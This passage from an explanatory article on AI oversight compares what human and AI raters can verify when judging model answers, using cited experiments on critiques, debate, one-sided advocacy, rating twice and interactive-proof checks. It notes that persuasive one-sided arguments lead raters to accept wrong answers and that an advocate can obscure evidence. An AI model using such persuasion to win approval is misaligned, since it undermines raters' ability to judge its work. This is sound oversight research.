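| **Raters can check the outcome** | Both work. Outcome supervision is cheaper, and process supervision also catches bad reasoning behind right answers. Example: a school problem with an answer key. | Outcome supervision works. Example: a chip layout whose area and power use can be measured. |
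| **Raters can't check the outcome** | Process supervision works. Example: a readable proof of a new theorem. | Neither works without further evidence. Example: an unreadable proof of a new theorem. |

Raters lose the least from not seeing the reasoning when they can check the outcome but not the steps, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. When they have an answer key and could follow the steps, hiding the steps leaves them knowing less about whether the method was sound. When they can check neither, they couldn't have checked the hidden steps anyway, but not seeing those steps may protect them from being persuaded.

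The loss is greatest when raters can check the steps but not the final answer. The rater who catches 70% of unsound steps has a $J$ of 0.46 on 20-step proofs and can point to the step that looks wrong, but her $J$ is 0 if she sees only the last line. For a new result with a short answer, she can at best judge whether the answer is plausible, so training would reward plausible answers. Methods that turn outcomes into step scores wouldn't help, because they need outcomes that someone can check.

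## Giving raters something to check besides the model's own argument

Hiding the steps does the most harm when a rater could have checked them, but a rater who sees the steps won't necessarily check them. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three AI judges on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the judges reacted to the final answer but apparently ignored the steps. When the researchers changed a number in the middle of a solution so that it no longer fitted the steps around it, the judges accepted as many solutions as before, between 92% and 98%. When the researchers changed only the final answer, the three judges' acceptance rates fell to 18%, 34% and 71%.

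Developers can give raters other material to check, or change when raters see the model's argument.

| What the rater receives besides the answer | What she can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate or a set of tests | Whether the answer passes | The check covers only part of the claim, or a test is wrong |
| Quotations from a source | Whether the source contains the words and they support the answer | The quotations leave out what counts against the answer |
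| A critique by a separate model or person | The particular fault it alleges | The critic misses a fault or invents one, or the rater takes its word |
| A debate between two models | Each side's objections to the other | The wrong side argues better |
| Replies to her own questions | One small part of the claim at a time | Her questions miss the error, or she makes a mistake |
| The model's reasoning, after she has given a first verdict | Whether the reasoning justifies a change of mind | She changes her mind for a bad reason |

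### Tests and quotations

A certificate is the safest of these, because the rater can confirm the whole claim without trusting anyone. Few programs come with one, so raters usually rely on tests, which can be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an audit of BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of 1,140 Python tasks. AI evaluators did most of the reviewing and flagged problems in 646 tasks. They recorded 358 faulty tests and 243 that a trivial program could pass.

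In one task, a program had to simplify file names. Three of the names reduced to "txt", and the test expected three files called "txt" in one folder, which no real file system allows. Every correct program gave the files different names and so failed the test. A rater who saw only "test failed" would have rejected all of these programs, but one who could read the test might have noticed the mistake.

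Quotations help when the evidence is in a document. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. But quotations are much less useful when the model picks only those that suit its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged an answer that a single adviser argued for. Many of their errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A second party with no stake in the answer could have pointed out what was missing.

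### An independent critique

Elasky and colleagues tested whether such a critic helps AI judges. In each of five pairings, a stronger model answered problems and a weaker one judged the answers. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid. They checked the programming answers against hidden tests and the puzzle answers against a hidden grid.

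The judge always saw the problem and the answer, which was a program or a grid. In one condition it saw nothing else. In another, it also saw the answering model's argument for its answer (advocacy). In a third, it saw a critique in which a separate copy of the stronger model agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave its reasons. No model was assigned a position, so advocates defended their own answers and critics were free to agree.

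The paper gives errors as shares of all answers. The next table converts them to acceptance rates, with correct answers first and wrong ones second.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Answer alone | $J$ | With advocacy | $J$ | With one critique | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 94% / 65% | 0.29 | 95% / 61% | 0.34 | 95% / 30% | 0.65 |
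| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 83% / 36% | 0.47 | 99% / 49% | 0.50 | 100% / 24% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 65% / 40% | 0.25 | 96% / 70% | 0.26 | 99% / 49% | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 95% / 40% | 0.54 | 93% / 42% | 0.52 | 95% / 46% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 79% / 32% | 0.46 | 84% / 38% | 0.46 | 83% / 32% | 0.51 |

(The Gemini figures are approximate, because the judge didn't always see the same answers in each condition.)

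Advocacy hardly changed $J$ in any pairing. On the puzzles, it led judges to accept many correct answers they had rejected when they saw the grid alone, but also many more wrong ones. A critique led them to accept just as many of those correct answers, with far fewer wrong ones. Compared with advocacy, it raised $J$ by 0.24 to 0.31 in the first three pairings and made little difference in the last two.

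Elasky and colleagues measure the same effect by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "wrong" verdicts. The F1 score for either verdict is high only if the judge is usually right when giving it and gives it to most of the answers that deserve it. They compare advocacy with a full debate, in which the answering model and the critic also replied to each other. Judges scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with advocacy in the first three pairings. The first difference fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

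In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so the replies added almost nothing. For the first pairing, a critique and verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, and a full debate cost about 6. Extra text without a critic didn't help either. With two independent advocates on the programming tasks, macro-F1 didn't clearly change for the larger judge and fell for the smaller one.

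A good critique tells the judge where to look for an error, so the judge can check it without having to trust the critic. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree, a branching diagram, with $n$ nodes and a given total. The total is the sum, over all nodes, of the number of nodes in the branch that starts there. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program tried to build a tree for any total of $n$ or more. Given only the program, the judge traced the problem's examples and one trivial case, found that they worked, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it for itself, tried three nodes with a total below 5, and saw the program fail.

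### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is with the answer alone, and that the judge must check what the critic says.

The critics' own verdicts illustrate the first condition. In the three pairings where critiques helped, the critic's $J$ was 0.68, 0.76 and 0.46, well above the judge's 0.29, 0.47 and 0.25 with the answer alone. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic's 0.42 was worse than its judge's 0.54, and the smaller Qwen critic only matched its judge at 0.46. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough to make critiques helpful.

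For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' responses and record whether each judge had done its own checking. The three judges that benefited had checked in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. No person verified these labels, but moderate labelling errors wouldn't explain drops this large.

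In one case, the gpt-oss judge accepted a faulty program with a stated confidence of 0.99, even though the critic had correctly objected that the program failed when its input was zero. The judge had replied, incorrectly, that the program handled zero as a special case.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough on its own. In the successful pairings, the judge with a critique did about as well as the critic alone (0.65 against 0.68, 0.76 against 0.76, and 0.50 against 0.46), so a developer who wanted only accurate verdicts could have skipped the weaker judge and used the critic's verdicts. Keeping a separate judge makes sense if the critic might be biased, for instance because it is a copy of the model that gave the answer. But these critics had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weak judge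 would resist a critic that did.

A critique also helps much less when the judge is better. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with the answer alone but stayed at 0.85 with a critique, so the critique's advantage fell from 18.5 points to 4.6.

Critics also made mistakes, mostly by endorsing wrong answers, which they did 22% to 53% of the time. They objected to 1% to 5% of correct answers in four pairings and to 16% in the fifth. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. It repeated the trace after the answering model pointed out the missing line. A judge can't easily spot such a mistake without running the program.

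The researchers left out mathematics problems with a short final answer after trying a few. In one, the critic confirmed a wrong answer of 300 after checking the arithmetic but not the interpretation of the question. In another, the answer was right, but the critic accepted the main step without verifying it. Their results for code and puzzles may not carry over to the short mathematical answers that are hardest for raters to check.

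### Debates in front of people

To find out whether a debate helps, researchers need to know how well raters would have done without any argument. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* recommends comparing raters who see a debate with raters who hear no argument and with raters who hear one adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. If raters who see a debate do better than those with a single adviser but no better than those who hear no argument, the debate may only be undoing harm that the adviser caused.

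The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who could read the story argued for different answers, quoting passages in support. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without any argument, while human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

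Those judges did not have the story, so a debate could help simply by showing them quotations from it. A rater with a mathematics problem already has all the information in the question. The judge also had everything it needed in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, and there a debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or funded research into them and then lost interest. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an argument, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one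 statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the advocacy condition, one copy defended one of the statements and answered questions.

| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One-sided advocacy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Advocacy made people more confident but no more accurate. Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, but the 16-point gain probably overstates its effect. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so if people were guessing, their accuracy would have tended to rise towards 50% if they had simply guessed again. The published percentages are consistent with a group of about 92 people, and at that size the final accuracy of 57.6% is only one and a half standard errors above chance.

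Two other groups also read debates before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, and the final figure was about three standard errors above chance. So debate seems to help people who know little about a topic, though they still chose the false statement about two times in five.

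Combining people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

AI judges benefited less from the debates, perhaps because they already knew many of the facts. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. They didn't vary this gap directly, and their questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to follow a long derivation.

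### Rating twice

These participants gave one verdict before reading any argument and another afterward. Developers could collect ratings the same way, showing raters the answer alone and then the reasoning. The model's argument can't influence the first verdict, and the second lets raters credit correct work they rejected at first.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers, which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice.

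The adviser was right in 218 of the one-sided sessions and wrong in the other 230. Converting the paper's percentages to whole numbers of sessions gives these rates of agreement with the adviser.

| When the person agreed with the adviser's position | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | $J$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the advice | 62% | 39% | 0.23 |
| After the advice | 84% | 63% | 0.21 |
| Both before and after | 56% | 32% | 0.24 |

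The advice raised agreement by about 22 percentage points when it was right and 23 when it was wrong, even though the adviser cited sources in both cases. People switched to the adviser's side in 133 sessions, 62 times to the right answer and 71 times to the wrong one, which is about what chance would produce.

A developer with both verdicts could give credit only when a rater accepts the answer both times. Here that would have halved the false acceptance rate compared with using the second verdict alone, but 44% of the right claims would have gone without credit, up from 16%. The rule makes raters stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rating twice is more useful for deciding which answers to examine more closely. If raters reject an answer on sight and accept it after reading the reasoning, either the reasoning contains something they could check or it merely persuaded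 them. An expert could look at a sample of these cases to find out which.

A person's first verdict may also influence their second, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. A developer can avoid this with AI judges by collecting the two verdicts in separate sessions.

### Discussion as an interactive proof

Raters can question a model's argument rather than simply accept it. Zhang and colleagues analyse this questioning as an interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited resources. The verifier asks for details, and only the checks she carries out herself count as evidence.

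In their protocol, the claim stays fixed while a person chooses what to check and the model supplies what she asks for. Each passed check adds evidence. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model replies. Questions that only clarify something add no evidence.

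A classic example, which the paper uses, is Freivalds' test for multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose a model claims that $AB=C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a model multiplies two-by-two tables $A$ and $B$ and reports the product as $C$, but the last entry of $C$ is 51 instead of 50. The rater can test the answer by picking a column $r$ of random zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $r$ is $(0,1)$, she gets $(22,50)$ and $(22,51)$, which reveals the error. If $r$ is $(1,0)$, both results are $(19,43)$ and the test misses it. Two of the four possible columns reveal this error, and for tables of any size, a wrong product fails the test at least half the time. Five independent tests therefore have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing a wrong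 product. For 60-by-60 tables, each test takes about 11,000 multiplications, while redoing the whole product by the standard method takes 216,000.

Random checks work much less well when an error affects only a small part of the claim. In the earlier conference schedule example, a rater who checked requirements at random would need about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the one broken requirement among 200, three times as many as checking the whole list would take.

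Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes and inadequate replies, so extra checks can make a true claim more likely to be rejected. They prove that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model replies adequately and the person checks correctly. Suppose the model replies adequately 98% of the time and the person checks correctly 97% of the time. Suppose also that a wrong claim has a 50% chance of passing a check done correctly, and that any mistake by the person lets the wrong claim through.

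| Number of checks | True claims accepted, at least | False claims accepted, at most | $J$, at least |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 52% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 82% | 7% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.60 |

With these numbers, four checks give the best guaranteed $J$. Ten checks would reject nearly every false claim but could also reject 40% of the true ones.

The guarantees are only as reliable as the estimates of how likely a check is to catch an error. That chance can be calculated for matrix products, but for a long proof in ordinary language, nobody knows how likely a question about one step is to expose a flaw, especially if the model influences which step the rater asks about. Splitting an argument into small parts doesn't always help people judge it. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. Judgments of the same step varied widely, and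 the combined verdict was unreliable.

No one has tested the protocol with people. In simulations where one AI model questioned another about hard exam questions, the answers that went unrevised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

### Deciding what raters should see

A developer can compare displays by testing them on problems with known answers. The test should include both correct and wrong answers, to measure how often raters accept each. A new display is better, however harmful each kind of error is, if it improves one of these rates without worsening the other. For example, the critique for Qwen3.5-35B cut false acceptances from 65% to 30% without reducing correct acceptances overall.

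Usually both rates rise, and the developer has to decide how many extra wrong answers are worth accepting for the sake of the extra correct ones. Let $b$ be the base rate, $\Delta a$ the rise in the correct acceptance rate and $\Delta f$ the rise in the false acceptance rate. If accepting a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the new display is worthwhile when

$$k<\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta f}.$$

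The right-hand side is the number of extra correct answers accepted for each extra wrong one. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzles, it accepted 22 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones with advocacy than with the answer alone, so advocacy was worthwhile only if a false acceptance did less than 1.6 times as much harm as a missed correct answer. With a critique, it accepted 24 more correct answers and 4 more wrong ones, which raised that limit to 6 times.

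The Qwen3-8B judge that Tu and colleagues tested on school mathematics shows how much the base rate matters. With the reasoning, it accepted 111 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones. Showing the reasoning was therefore worthwhile unless a false acceptance did about 8 times as much harm as a missed correct answer. The base rate there was 94%. At a base rate of 20% with the same acceptance rates,

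$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.236}{0.467}\approx0.13,$$

so showing the reasoning would be worthwhile only if missing a correct answer did about 8 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

The threshold of 8 is uncertain because the test included only 30 wrong answers. Varying the rise in false acceptances by up to one standard error in either direction gives thresholds from about 6.5 to 10.

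This calculation suits ratings that decide which answers people use. In training, $J$ matters more, and showing the reasoning lowered this judge's $J$ from 0.36 to 0.13. Showing the reasoning could therefore be better for sorting finished answers to easy problems but worse for training a model on them.

A developer also can't assume that acceptance rates measured on easy problems will hold on harder ones. On the balanced set of competition problems, the same judge's correct acceptance rate rose by 11 percentage points and its false acceptance rate by 31. At a 20% base rate, that would make the threshold about 0.09 instead of 0.13. The test problems should therefore be about as hard as the ones raters will face, which is difficult when nobody has solved problems that hard.
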